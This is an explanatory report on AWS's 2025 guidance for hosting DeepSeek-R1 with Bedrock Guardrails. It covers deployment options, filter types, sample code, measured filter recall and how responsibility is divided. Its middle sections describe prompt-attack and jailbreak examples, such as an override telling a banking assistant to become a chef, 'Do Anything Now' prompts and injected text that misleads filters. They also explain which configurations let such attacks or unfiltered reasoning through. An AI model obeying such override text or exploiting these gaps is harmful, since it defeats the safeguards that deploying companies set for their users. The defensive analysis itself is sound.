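# AWS's Guidance on Hosting DeepSeek-R1 with Bedrock Guardrails, January to March 2025

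## What AWS offered and announced between January and March 2025

Between 30 January and 10 March 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, made DeepSeek-R1 available to its customers in several forms. DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek. In the posts announcing this, AWS also advised customers to use the model with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, an AWS product that checks a model's input and output against rules the customer has set. By March, AWS was also advising customers to test the model themselves.

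DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, and its claim to have trained the model cheaply unsettled investors. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train such models, lost about $600 billion in market value the following Monday, as CRN's *AWS Adds DeepSeek's R1 AI Model To Amazon Bedrock, SageMaker* (2025) reported. AWS was offering R1 ten days after its release.

### The model and its open weights

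R1 is a reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes out a step-by-step chain of thought, which the user can read. DeepSeek made it by further training an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. Only 37 billion of them are active at a time, according to AWS's January how-to post, *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*. This is because R1 has a "mixture of experts" design, in which a routing step sends each piece of text through only a few of the network's many specialised parts.

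That design saves computation but not memory, because the machine must keep every expert loaded. In the 8-bit number format that AWS used, each parameter takes one byte, so the weights alone take up about 671 gigabytes. AWS put the minimum at 800 gigabytes of fast memory and used a machine that few companies own, with eight Nvidia H200 chips and a total of 1,128 gigabytes.

They may, however, rent one and run R1 on it without asking permission. DeepSeek published the model's weights (its parameters, as files) under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and sell the licensed work. The developer of a closed model keeps these files and decides who may run them, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model and enough memory can run it without connecting to the developer's servers. AWS could therefore host R1 on its own computers without DeepSeek's involvement.

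Hosting R1 on AWS mattered commercially because many organisations had restricted their employees' use of DeepSeek over data security, privacy and national security, as AWSInsider's *Brand-New DeepSeek AI on AWS* (2025) reported. Hosting by an American company changes where a customer's prompts go but not the model's weights, so what R1 will and won't say is the same on Amazon's servers as on DeepSeek's unless somebody adds a filter or retrains the model.

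DeepSeek also released six distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1's outputs. It built them on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, two families of open-weight models. They range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and run on much cheaper hardware than R1 does. A distilled model is a different model from R1, so testing one doesn't establish how the other behaves.

### Four routes on 30 January

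The distilled models came to AWS first. In a LinkedIn post in the week of 27 January, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told customers that they could already run them. The full R1 followed that Thursday, 30 January, when AWS (2025) published *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS*. The post, by Channy Yun, one of AWS's developer advocates, describes four ways to deploy the family, which differ in how much work they leave to the customer.

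Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for using models from many developers through one programming interface, and Bedrock Marketplace is a catalogue of more than 100 models within it. A customer who chose R1 there selected the type and number of machines, from 1 to 100, and AWS set the model up on them. AWS owned and maintained the hardware, but the customer decided how much of it to keep running and paid by the hour for each machine, with no separate charge for the model. The how-to post ends with instructions for deleting the deployment, since AWS charges the same rate for machines when they are idle.

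SageMaker JumpStart offered the same full model, also priced by the hour. SageMaker is AWS's set of tools for data scientists who build and train models, and JumpStart is its catalogue of ready-made models. Customers got more access to the underlying infrastructure, including logs and debugging tools, and ran the model inside a private network they controlled. JumpStart used one of the eight-chip machines by default. Customers first had to check that their account was allowed to rent one and, if not, request a higher limit.

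For the distilled models AWS offered Custom Model Import, a Bedrock feature that runs weights which the customer supplies. The customer copied the public files into AWS storage and imported them, and AWS then ran the model without the customer choosing or managing any machines. Charges depended on how many copies of the model were active, counted in five-minute windows. Only the versions built on Llama qualified. (AWS gave their size as 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which is really the range of all six distilled models; the two Llama versions have 8 and 70 billion.)

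The last route left the most work to the customer. It used Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), AWS's basic service for renting virtual servers. The customer rented a server with Trainium or Inferentia chips, which Amazon designed as an alternative to Nvidia's, installed vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and downloaded a distilled model from the public repository Hugging Face. AWS maintained the physical machine and billed for it by the hour, while the customer managed everything that ran on it.

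None of the four routes charged by the amount of text the model processed. Even a company that wanted to send the full R1 a few hundred questions a day still had to rent an eight-chip server.

### The managed launch of 10 March

In February, AWS added distilled Llama and Qwen models to Bedrock Marketplace and JumpStart, according to an analyst's commentary, *AWS Offers Deepseek-R1 on Amazon Bedrock as US Companies Embrace the Chinese Startup* (Valle, 2025). The larger change came on 10 March, when AWS began to offer the full R1 as a fully managed, or "serverless", model, which runs on servers the customer doesn't manage. AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*, also by Yun, explains that the customer requests access to R1 in the Bedrock console and then sends it text from a program or a chat window. The customer pays for each token, a word or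 fragment of a word, that the model reads or writes.

The managed version also worked with Converse, a Bedrock API call that uses the same format for different models, so customers can switch models with little rewriting of code. The Marketplace version did not support Converse in January. AWS offered managed R1 in three US regions, Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, and routed requests among them.

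AWS called itself the first cloud provider to deliver R1 as a "fully managed, generally available model". Virtualization Review's *AWS First Cloud Giant to Offer DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model* (2025) repeated the claim as fact in its headline, but its text said only that AWS "claimed to be the first". Valle accepted the claim as worded but pointed out that Microsoft, Google Cloud and Nvidia had made R1 available weeks earlier, and that Microsoft had been the first company to price it by the token. AWS's claim therefore depends on the qualifiers "fully managed" and "generally available".

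AWS also wrote on 10 March that "thousands of customers" had deployed DeepSeek's models in Bedrock since 30 January. The figure covers both Bedrock Marketplace and Custom Model Import, so it includes users of the full R1 and of the smaller distilled versions. Many probably used the distilled versions, because the full model was expensive to run. AWS did not separate trial deployments from products in use, or report how many of these customers had turned on a guardrail.

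### How the safety recommendations changed

Every announcement came with safety advice, but the wording varied. *Protect your DeepSeek model deployments with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the AWS post devoted to the subject, appeared no earlier than 30 January and no later than 10 March. It describes R1 as available through Marketplace and JumpStart, which was true only from 30 January, and omits the managed version from its list of deployment options, which suggests a date before 10 March. Yun's March post links to it, but AWS added links to that post on 13 March, so this one may be a later addition. The latest possible date comes instead from a 10 March article on the Hong Kong site unwire.hk (2025), which already refers readers to the guardrails post.

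On the day of the managed launch, AWS also issued a short, separately worded product notice, *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). The advice appears below in date order.

| Date (2025) | Where | AWS's wording | What AWS recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | AWS's how-to post | "we recommend", because R1 is "an emerging model" | Guardrails |
| 30 January | AWS's news post | "highly recommend" | Guardrails |
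| 30 January to 10 March | AWS's guardrails post | "strongly recommend"; certain filters are "critical" | Threat modelling, plus filters for prompt attacks, harmful content, restricted topics and sensitive information |
| 10 March | AWS's product notice | "highly recommend" | Guardrails |
| 10 March | AWS's news post on the managed launch | "strongly recommend" | Guardrails and model evaluation |

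The adverbs AWS used don't show steadily growing concern. AWS published "highly" and "strongly" on the same day in March, and a plain "recommend" and a "highly recommend" together in January. Different people wrote these posts, and the adverbs may differ only for that reason. The how-to post also uses "strongly recommend", though not for guardrails but for keeping JumpStart's default settings and its network isolation, which stops the software running the model from making outside connections.

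The scope of the advice is better evidence of change. In January AWS recommended a filter. The guardrails post added threat modelling, in which a company works out how somebody might attack or misuse its system and matches a defence to each danger. It also described guardrails as one part of a wider security strategy, not sufficient alone. In March Yun's post added model evaluation, Bedrock's tools for scoring a model on test questions, either automatically or with human raters. This was a real addition because an evaluation can show the customer whether the model suits the job, whereas a filter limits what the model's users see.

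As AWS widened its recommendation, it also tied its reasons less and less to DeepSeek's model in particular. The January how-to post gives a reason specific to R1, that the model was new. The guardrails post cites prompt injection (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model), harmful output and "other risks identified in recent assessments", but presents these as common to open-weight models in general. By March, the advice on privacy, bias and monitoring opens by saying that it applies to "all AI solutions".

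Using a guardrail remained a recommendation throughout. The March instructions explain how to get access to R1, ask it a question about holiday savings and call it with sample code before they explain how to create a guardrail, and the sample code doesn't include one. The January how-to post uses milder wording, but its complete sample programs check both the prompt and the answer.

### Why AWS wanted the model

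AWS was open about its commercial interest. On 31 January, the day after the launch, AWS director Ankur Mehrotra told Fortune that the company had built its AI business on the expectation that "no one model will be sufficient" for every customer, and that R1's sudden rise bore this out (Del Rey, 2025, *Amazon is jumping on the DeepSeek wave*). "It's all about model choice," he said. Del Rey compared the approach to Amazon's online shop, which also depends on a wide selection.

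Mehrotra acknowledged that R1 is slower than Amazon's own Nova models because it reasons at length before answering, though this can make it more accurate. He thought it too early to know which business uses would suit R1 best. AWS could tolerate that uncertainty because it charged for machines whichever model ran on them, so it could profit from R1 without depending on its success. An executive at an AWS partner firm, whom CRN did not name, took the message to be that Bedrock would also offer the next model to make headlines.

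This strategy also helps explain the safety advice. A host that aims to add popular models within days of their release will often offer models that few people have tested. A filter that works with any of these models lets the host add them that quickly, and AWS also sells the filter.

### R1's status on Bedrock now

AWS is now retiring the managed R1. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists the model as "Legacy" from 30 September 2026, with an end of life on 30 March 2027. The model card, AWS's *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the same end date. New customers cannot start using a Legacy model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity. After the end date, requests will fail unless a customer has a private arrangement with the provider. AWS will not move customers to a newer model automatically, so they must change their own code before then.

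AWS gave the same two dates in the schedule to R1 and more than twenty other models, including several versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma 3, Mistral 7B, two of Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's V3.1. AWS appears to be retiring older open-weight models rather than judging R1 unsafe. The weights are still public, so a customer who wants to keep using R1 after March 2027 can download them and run the model on rented machines.

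## How the recommended filters and evaluations work

AWS uses the term "policies" for the rules in a guardrail. Bedrock applies these policies without changing R1's weights. If the policies miss a harmful answer, the user receives it as R1 wrote it.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a bank has built a customer-service assistant on R1 and attached a guardrail. When someone types a question, Bedrock checks it against all the bank's policies in parallel, to save time. If the question violates any of them, the user gets a message the bank wrote in advance instead of an answer from R1. Otherwise R1 answers, and Bedrock checks the answer against the policies too. Bedrock may then return the answer unchanged, mask personal details in it, or replace it with the bank's message.

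The bank always pays for the checks. It pays nothing for R1 if Bedrock blocks the question, but it still pays if Bedrock blocks the answer, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. The policies use their own models, which AWS updates automatically from time to time. A guardrail that passed a customer's tests in March could therefore behave differently in June, and AWS advises customers to keep testing.

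### The six kinds of policy

Content filters detect hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. The misconduct filter covers crime. In a demonstration in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, it blocked a request for instructions on breaking into a company's network. The customer sets each filter's strength to none, low, medium or high. A higher setting also blocks text that the filter classifies as harmful with less confidence, so it blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text.

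The prompt-attack filter checks for attempts to bypass the rules, whatever the subject. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a user who tells a banking assistant to ignore everything it was told earlier, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. The recipe is harmless, but the user has overridden the bank's instructions. The filter also checks for jailbreaks, such as the "Do Anything Now" prompts that ask a model to play a character without restrictions.

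To set up a denied topic, the customer describes a subject that the assistant should avoid. In AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), a guardrail with the denied topic "Fiduciary Advice" blocks a user's question about how to invest for a retirement income of $5,000 a month. The user doesn't use the word "fiduciary", so the filter must identify the topic by meaning.

Word filters are cruder because they match exact words or phrases, such as profanity or a competitor's name. Yun's March post gives the example of filtering "politics". That filter would block a question about office politics but allow one about the Chinese Communist Party that didn't use the word.

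Sensitive-information filters look for personal details, such as names, addresses and social security numbers, and for patterns the customer defines, such as the format of an account number. They can block the text or mask the detail, so that "my name is Zaid" becomes "my name is {NAME}". In early 2025, masking worked only on the model's answers, so the guardrail had to reject any prompt containing a detail the customer had chosen to filter.

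Contextual grounding checks compare an answer with a source text and with the user's question. If the bank's assistant answers from a list of fees and quotes a fee that isn't on the list, the answer should get a low grounding score. If the user asked about cards and the answer is about mortgages, it should get a low relevance score. The guardrail blocks answers that score below thresholds the customer sets. These checks can't verify facts without a source text.

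Automated Reasoning checks were in "gated preview" in early 2025, so customers needed AWS's approval to use them. The customer uploads a document of rules, such as a company's leave policy, and AWS's software turns it into statements in formal logic. The software translates each of the model's answers into the same form and tests whether the answer contradicts the rules. If the policy requires a year of service for leave, and an answer from R1 treats an employee with six months as eligible, the check can prove that the answer is wrong.

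That proof covers only what the rules mention. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The check might accept this if the rules don't cover whether a note is genuine. The checks currently work only in English. They return findings for the customer's program to handle and don't block anything themselves.

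### AWS's sample code

Customers can attach a guardrail in two ways. With ApplyGuardrail, the customer's own program sends text to the guardrail and acts on the result, so the model can run anywhere. With the built-in method, the program specifies a guardrail when it calls R1 through InvokeModel or Converse, and Bedrock checks the text within the same call.

The January how-to post uses ApplyGuardrail. Its sample program for Bedrock Marketplace, which asks R1 what 1+1 is, makes three calls:

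1. The program sends the user's prompt to ApplyGuardrail, labelled as input. If the guardrail intervenes, the program returns "Input blocked" with the guardrail's message and stops.
2. It places the prompt in a template and sends that to R1. The template tells R1 that it is an AI assistant, adds "Do as the user asks", and ends with the marker that opens R1's reasoning.
3. It sends everything R1 generated to ApplyGuardrail, labelled as output, and returns the text if the guardrail doesn't intervene.

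"Do as the user asks" is an odd instruction for a program that demonstrates safeguards. It sets no limits, so any refusal has to come from R1's training or the guardrail. AWS probably meant it as a placeholder for the developer's own instructions but doesn't tell readers to replace it.

If a developer leaves out the first call, a jailbreak reaches R1. The output check can still recognise violent or hateful text, but the prompt-attack filter examines only prompts, so the banking assistant's pizza recipe would get through. Without the third call, nothing examines R1's answer, which can be harmful even when the question looks innocent, and nothing masks personal details. The developer may not notice either omission, because R1 answers as usual and no error appears. A failed check is safer than a missing one because the sample stops when it hits an error.

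The sample also wrongly treats masked text as blocked. ApplyGuardrail returns "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED" in both cases, and the program doesn't distinguish between them. If an answer needed only one name masked, the user would see "Output blocked:" followed by the answer with the name masked.

The built-in method leaves fewer steps to forget, but developers who use InvokeModel must still put tags around the user's words. InvokeModel sends R1 the developer's instructions and the user's words as one piece of text, and the two can look alike. For example, a developer's "You are a banking assistant" resembles a user's "You are a chemistry expert". AWS warns that the guardrail won't filter prompt attacks without the tags. It checks only the tagged text for these attacks, so this filter would also miss hidden instructions in a web page that the developer pastes outside the tags. AWS requires tags only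 for InvokeModel; Converse already keeps instructions and user messages in separate fields.

### Which method worked with R1

AWS's posts conflict on which guardrail methods work with Bedrock Marketplace. According to the January how-to post, guardrails supported "only the ApplyGuardrail API" for R1 on Marketplace and JumpStart at the time of writing. But in the guardrails post, AWS describes the built-in method as suitable for models on Marketplace and Custom Model Import.

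AWS's general documentation tends to support the guardrails post. According to *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*, customers who access Marketplace models through Bedrock's APIs can use them "natively" with Guardrails. But that document covers the whole catalogue and doesn't mention R1, whereas the January restriction was specific to R1. *Bedrock Guardrails with DeepSeek*, an answer on AWS's support forum, re:Post, repeats the restriction, but it lists the January post as a source, so it isn't independent confirmation.

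Most likely, the restriction was real at launch and the guardrails post described Marketplace in general. The post's worked example doesn't show whether the restriction applied, because it uses the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model through Custom Model Import. It is unclear whether or when the restriction on Marketplace R1 ended. ApplyGuardrail was the safe choice for Marketplace R1 customers because both posts say it worked. The managed R1 released on 10 March supported InvokeModel and Converse, and the Converse format in AWS's *DeepSeek models* includes a guardrail field.

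### Whether guardrails check R1's reasoning

R1's chain of thought can contain content that its answer leaves out. The way the developer calls the model determines whether a guardrail checks the chain of thought.

Guardrails cover model responses "excluding reasoning content blocks", according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. These blocks hold the model's chain of thought, according to AWS's *ReasoningContentBlock*. Converse returns R1's reasoning in such a block, separate from the answer, so a guardrail on Converse checks only the answer. InvokeModel returns the reasoning and answer in a single text field with no reasoning block, so a guardrail presumably checks both, though AWS doesn't state this outright. ApplyGuardrail checks whatever text it receives, and the January sample sends it everything.

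| Method | Who runs the checks | Prompt-attack filter | R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApplyGuardrail, as in the January sample | The customer's program | Runs on the user's prompt | The guardrail checks it |
| InvokeModel with a guardrail | Bedrock | Runs only if the developer tags the user's words | The guardrail probably checks it |
| Converse with a guardrail | Bedrock | Runs without tags | The guardrail skips it |

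A developer who uses Converse and shows users the reasoning is therefore showing them unfiltered text. Yun's March sample avoids this by printing only the answer. Developers who want to display the reasoning can pass it through ApplyGuardrail first, but this may cause more false alarms, since R1's reasoning may discuss a forbidden subject even when its answer is a refusal.

### Security measures around the model

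The guardrails post also describes security measures that do not filter or evaluate the model's text. AWS scans the software packages that run the models for known vulnerabilities, and it accepts weights only as Safetensors files, a format that stores numbers without executable code. This stops a downloaded model from running a malicious program on the server.

The other measures are AWS's usual ones: encryption, private networks, logs, and limits on who may call a model. They address dangers that a text filter can't, such as an intruder copying a company's fine-tuned model. AWS refers customers to two public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, the OWASP Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, to help them work out which dangers apply.

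### Model evaluation

In the evaluations AWS recommended in March, the customer chooses a prompt dataset from AWS or supplies its own, and can run the same test on several models to compare them. AWS offers automatic scores for accuracy, robustness and toxicity. Human raters judge qualities that are harder to compute, such as relevance, style and fit with a company's "brand voice".

These measures miss much of what a security team would want to know about R1. Toxicity scores measure abusive language, so they don't detect politely worded instructions for making a weapon. Robustness usually means that answers stay good when a prompt contains small changes such as typing errors. A model can be robust in this sense and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to defeat its refusals.

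Political slant can also go undetected in the scores. An answer that repeats the Chinese government's position on Taiwan may be fluent and courteous, and it will lower the accuracy score only if the dataset includes a question about Taiwan with a different reference answer. Scores for single answers also don't show whether someone can hijack an agent, a model that uses tools and takes actions. To test this, someone has to give the model tools, plant hostile instructions in something it reads, and watch what it does.

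A customer could fill some of these gaps with its own jailbreak prompts or by asking human raters about political questions. But it would already have to know about these three risks, because AWS's March advice on R1 doesn't mention any of them.

### Changes to Guardrails since March 2025

AWS has since fixed several of these weaknesses. In April 2025 it extended masking to prompts and added a mode that reports what a guardrail would have done without blocking anything. It also let companies make a guardrail compulsory through their AWS permissions, so that Bedrock rejects any InvokeModel or Converse call that lacks it. That rule doesn't apply to the January sample for JumpStart, which calls R1 through SageMaker, so a developer using that sample can still forget a check.

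AWS released a second version of the content and topic filters, the Standard tier, on 24 June 2025. Its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes the new tier as better at handling misspellings and prompt attacks. The Standard tier covers about 60 languages. The original filters, now called the Classic tier, support only English, French and Spanish, which is a serious gap for a model that also works in Chinese.

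Existing guardrails stayed on Classic unless the customer changed them. AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* now recommends Standard for most uses. A company that followed AWS's advice when R1 launched and has not changed its guardrails since is therefore still on Classic, which AWS no longer recommends for most uses.

Automated Reasoning checks left preview on 6 August 2025. In June 2026 AWS added InvokeGuardrailChecks, an API call for agents with separate checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to extract a developer's instructions (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the call returns a numeric score for each check but blocks nothing, so the developer must again write the code that acts on the result.

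### How much the filters catch

AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) explains how customers can measure a guardrail for themselves. They collect harmful, safe and borderline examples, label each with the right outcome, and run them through ApplyGuardrail, which costs less than running the model as well. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guardrail catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that it wrongly flags. AWS combines them as follows:

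balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

In AWS's own tests across 14 common languages, the Standard tier's harmful-content filters had recall over 78% and balanced accuracy over 88%. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 2%. Because most messages are harmless, a filter with these rates could block more safe messages than harmful ones. If 100 out of 10,000 messages were harmful, it would catch 78 of them, miss 22 and wrongly block about 200 safe ones.

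AWS didn't publish absolute figures for Classic, the tier that corresponds to the filter it recommended to R1's first customers, but it reported that the Standard tier improved recall on prompt attacks by 30% over Classic. If AWS meant percentage points, Classic missed at least 30% of the attacks in the test, since recall can't exceed 100%. If it meant a relative gain, Classic missed at least 23%. A prompt that gets past the filter still has to work on R1, and the output check may catch the result.

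AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports a much higher figure for Automated Reasoning, "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". That figure is the best case, and recognising correct answers is a different task from catching harmful ones.

Outside researchers got lower figures for the content filter. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took safety rules from more than 150 policy documents, such as codes of conduct and regulations. They used language models with few restrictions to write examples that broke the rules, made safe counterparts on the same subjects, and tested 19 filters on both sets. Bedrock's filter caught 80% of the harmful examples in cybersecurity and 53% in finance. In the other ten subject areas it caught less than half, with a low of 27% for rules based on the EU's AI Act.

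Some of that gap arises because the benchmark includes offences, such as insider trading and forged evidence, that fit poorly into Bedrock's general categories. A careful customer would add such offences as denied topics. The paper appeared in June 2025, so it probably tested the older filter. Two of its nine authors are affiliated with Virtue AI, which sells AI security products, although none of the 19 filters was Virtue AI's.

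Bedrock's filter did much better than Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, which caught at most 14% of harmful text in any area. Bedrock's filter did worse in every area than IBM's small open model Granite Guardian 3B, which caught between 55% and 90%. As a group, the filters were more likely to miss harmful text than to block safe text. Kang and colleagues also added text designed to mislead the filters, such as a fake announcement that the list of forbidden categories had changed, and most of the filters remained vulnerable to it.

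## How the guidance divided responsibility between DeepSeek, AWS and the customer

AWS's contract makes the customer responsible for the result if a harmful answer gets past a guardrail. AWS uses softer language in its posts about R1. In the guardrails post, it calls preventing misuse, protecting sensitive information and complying with regulations "important opportunities" for organisations that adopt open-weight models.

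### The division in AWS's posts

Under the *Shared Responsibility Model*, which covers all AWS cloud services, AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. The customer secures what it does with those services, and has more to secure on services that give it more control, such as a rented server. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* applies the same rule to Bedrock, calling AWS's part security "of the cloud" and the customer's part security "in the cloud".

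The rule suits servers and databases, where the main danger is an intruder. It is harder to apply to a language model, which can do harm without a break-in. In its posts on R1, AWS made the customer responsible for the model's answers.

| Task | Who does it, according to AWS's posts |
|---|---|
| Training R1 and vouching for its abilities | DeepSeek |
| Protecting the servers, scanning the model's software and rejecting unsafe file formats | AWS |
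| Keeping prompts and answers from DeepSeek | AWS |
| Reviewing network, encryption and access settings before going live | Customer |
| Filtering text, checking for bias, monitoring results and evaluating the model | Customer |
| Working out likely attacks and complying with regulations | Customer |

No row covers testing R1's behaviour before it goes on sale, because AWS's posts give that job to nobody.

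AWS's blog posts attribute claims about R1's abilities to others. In March, AWS introduced the model's strengths in reasoning and coding with the words "According to DeepSeek", and the guardrails post cites DeepSeek's paper and unnamed third-party rankings. AWS is less careful on its sales page, *DeepSeek in Amazon Bedrock*, which credits the models with "exceptional levels of accuracy" and presents their visible reasoning as grounds for trusting them in high-stakes work. A customer who read only that page could reasonably assume that AWS had verified these claims.

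### What American hosting protects

DeepSeek's privacy policy allows it to collect data from users of its app or API and store that data in China. AWS re:Post's *Implementing DeepSeek AI model restrictions across your AWS organization* gives this as the reason many customers were worried. A bank that runs R1 on Bedrock avoids the problem because its prompts never go to DeepSeek. They are encrypted and sent to an Amazon data centre, where a copy of R1 answers them. For both managed R1 and R1 on Bedrock Marketplace, network isolation prevents the software that runs the model from sending prompts elsewhere.

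In January, AWS also promised not to share customers' data with model providers or use it to improve the models. In March, it repeated the promise not to share the data.

The contract adds some exceptions. The *Customer Agreement* (AWS, 2026) lets AWS disclose customers' content when the law or a binding government order requires it, normally after telling the customer. Managed R1 ran only in American data centres at launch, so a European company that used it to keep data from the Chinese authorities still risked disclosure to American ones. The *AWS Service Terms* (AWS, 2026) also let AWS give a model's provider information about a customer's use of the model, excluding the content, so AWS could tell DeepSeek how much a company uses R1 but not what it asks. These versions date from May and June 2026, and the wording may have been different when R1 launched.

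AWS has since made an exception to its promise for another developer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* says customers' inputs and outputs are "never shared with model providers". But according to Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, a single account-wide setting now sends prompts and outputs for certain models to Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days. The exception doesn't involve DeepSeek, but it means customers should check whether the promise holds for each model they use.

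None of these protections affects R1's answers, because the weights are the same wherever they run. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading a harmful answer, but the user still receives it unchanged. Network isolation covers only the software running the model, so it gives no protection if R1 writes insecure code and the customer runs that code elsewhere.

In March 2025, Business Insider reported that Amazon had told employees in internal guidelines to raise DeepSeek's privacy problems and pitch Amazon's own Nova models. This advice was consistent with AWS's public posts if it referred to DeepSeek's app and API, where the privacy problem was real. If employees raised the same objection to R1 on Bedrock, they contradicted AWS's promise that DeepSeek would not see the data. In either case, Amazon had a commercial reason to steer customers towards Nova.

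### Safety testing at AWS and Microsoft

Neither AWS's posts nor its DeepSeek sales page reports any test of how R1 responds to harmful requests, and the AWS model card refers readers to a separate document for R1's development and performance. AWS may have tested R1 privately, but customers had no results to use.

AWS states in *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* that Bedrock's models are "inherently designed with safety mechanisms to prevent harmful outputs". This is the closest AWS comes to a claim about R1's safety, but the post doesn't mention R1 and offers no evidence for the claim. AWS didn't train R1, so any such mechanisms inside the model are DeepSeek's work.

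AWS accepts more responsibility for the models it makes. *Responsible use*, AWS's guide to its first Nova models, describes safety as a responsibility shared with customers and states AWS's goal of aligning the models with the company's usage policy. A company can't easily make that commitment about a model somebody else trained, although it can test the model and publish the results.

On 29 January, the day before AWS's launch, Microsoft announced that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog on Azure AI* says the work included automated assessments of the model's behaviour and "extensive security reviews".

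The post contains no scores, list of attacks or account of what the testers found. It doesn't identify the testers, though the context suggests Microsoft. They had little time, because DeepSeek had released R1 only nine days earlier. A customer could not tell how many of the attacks had succeeded, and might have taken "rigorous" to mean that R1 had passed. AWS's customers, by contrast, had no reason to think that anyone had done the testing for them.

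Microsoft turned its content filter on by default and let customers opt out, whereas AWS customers had to create a guardrail and attach it.

But Microsoft's default filter caught much less harmful text than Bedrock's in tests by Kang and colleagues. Suppose Microsoft's filter caught 14% of the harmful text from all its R1 customers, while Bedrock's caught 40% from the customers who used it. AWS's approach would then stop a larger share overall if guardrails covered more than 35% of its R1 traffic. AWS hasn't published that figure, so outsiders can't tell which approach protected more people.

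### The case for and against an optional filter

AWS presented its March cautions as applying to "all AI solutions". Every model does need checks for privacy and bias, but some need much more protection than others, and a customer could not tell from this wording whether R1 needed more than Nova. In AWS's defence, it would have needed evidence to justify a harsher warning about R1 alone, and it had published none. The general wording also let AWS avoid criticising a product it was selling.

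Amazon wrote on its news site that Bedrock Guardrails help to prevent harmful or inappropriate content, just as "guardrails on a highway prevent cars from veering off the road". The comparison describes the filter's purpose well enough but misrepresents who is responsible for it. A highway authority installs guardrails before it opens the road, and they protect careless drivers as well as careful ones. On Bedrock, each customer decides whether to use a guardrail, sets how strict it is and pays for it.

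There are good reasons to let customers choose. A hospital's assistant may have to discuss overdoses, and a security company may want R1 to explain how intruders break into a network. A filter strict enough for a children's homework app would keep R1 from doing either. Some customers already have their own filters and would pay twice if AWS required its guardrails. AWS also knows less than the customer about who will use an application, and its post on trust and safety describes configuring a guardrail as balancing performance against safety for a particular use.

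The main objection to making the filter optional is that it protects only the users of companies that set it up. Companies that have never thought about jailbreaks are less likely to create a guardrail, even though they are more likely to need one. Their customers can't add the missing guardrail, because they have no access to the settings and may not know which model they are talking to.

The need for flexibility justifies adjustable filters much better than it justifies leaving filters off at the start. Microsoft's opt-out would also have served the hospital and the security company, which would only have had to change a setting. AWS had a technical reason for leaving filters off in January, when customers had to write the checks into their own programs. That reason no longer applied to managed R1, which supported built-in guardrails. AWS could have attached a basic guardrail to every new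 customer's account and let customers remove it.

### What the contract assigns

Unlike the posts, which are advice, AWS's contract terms are binding. The *AWS Responsible AI Policy*, which AWS (2025) last updated a week before DeepSeek released R1, explicitly covers third-party models. It makes customers and their users responsible for all decisions, advice and actions based on a model's output. Customers must also comply with any laws that apply to their use, including the EU's AI Act.

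The policy requires more than the posts do when a customer uses AI for "consequential decisions", such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis. The customer must assess the risks and put in place suitable testing, human oversight and other safeguards. A bank could therefore run an unfiltered R1 assistant that gives out branch opening hours, but would need safeguards before using R1 to help decide who gets a loan. The policy doesn't require these safeguards to include Bedrock Guardrails.

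Another clause prohibits customers from intentionally circumventing safety filters or prompting models to break AWS's policies. Read literally, it would conflict with AWS's advice to test, because customers couldn't try jailbreaks on their own R1 assistants, which is the most direct way to find out whether the guardrail works. AWS presumably doesn't intend this, since its post on trust and safety suggests red-team testing.

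Neither AWS nor DeepSeek warrants the behaviour of managed R1. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names AWS as the seller and Hangzhou DeepSeek as the developer, and classes the model as "Third-Party Content". AWS gives no warranty of any kind on such content in its Customer Agreement. The customer also accepts DeepSeek's MIT licence, which supplies the model "as is" and excludes DeepSeek's liability.

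If someone sues AWS over a customer's use of its services, the customer must defend AWS and cover its losses, as far as the law allows. So if the bank's assistant gave a user ruinous advice and the user sued both companies, the bank could have to pay AWS's losses as well as its own.

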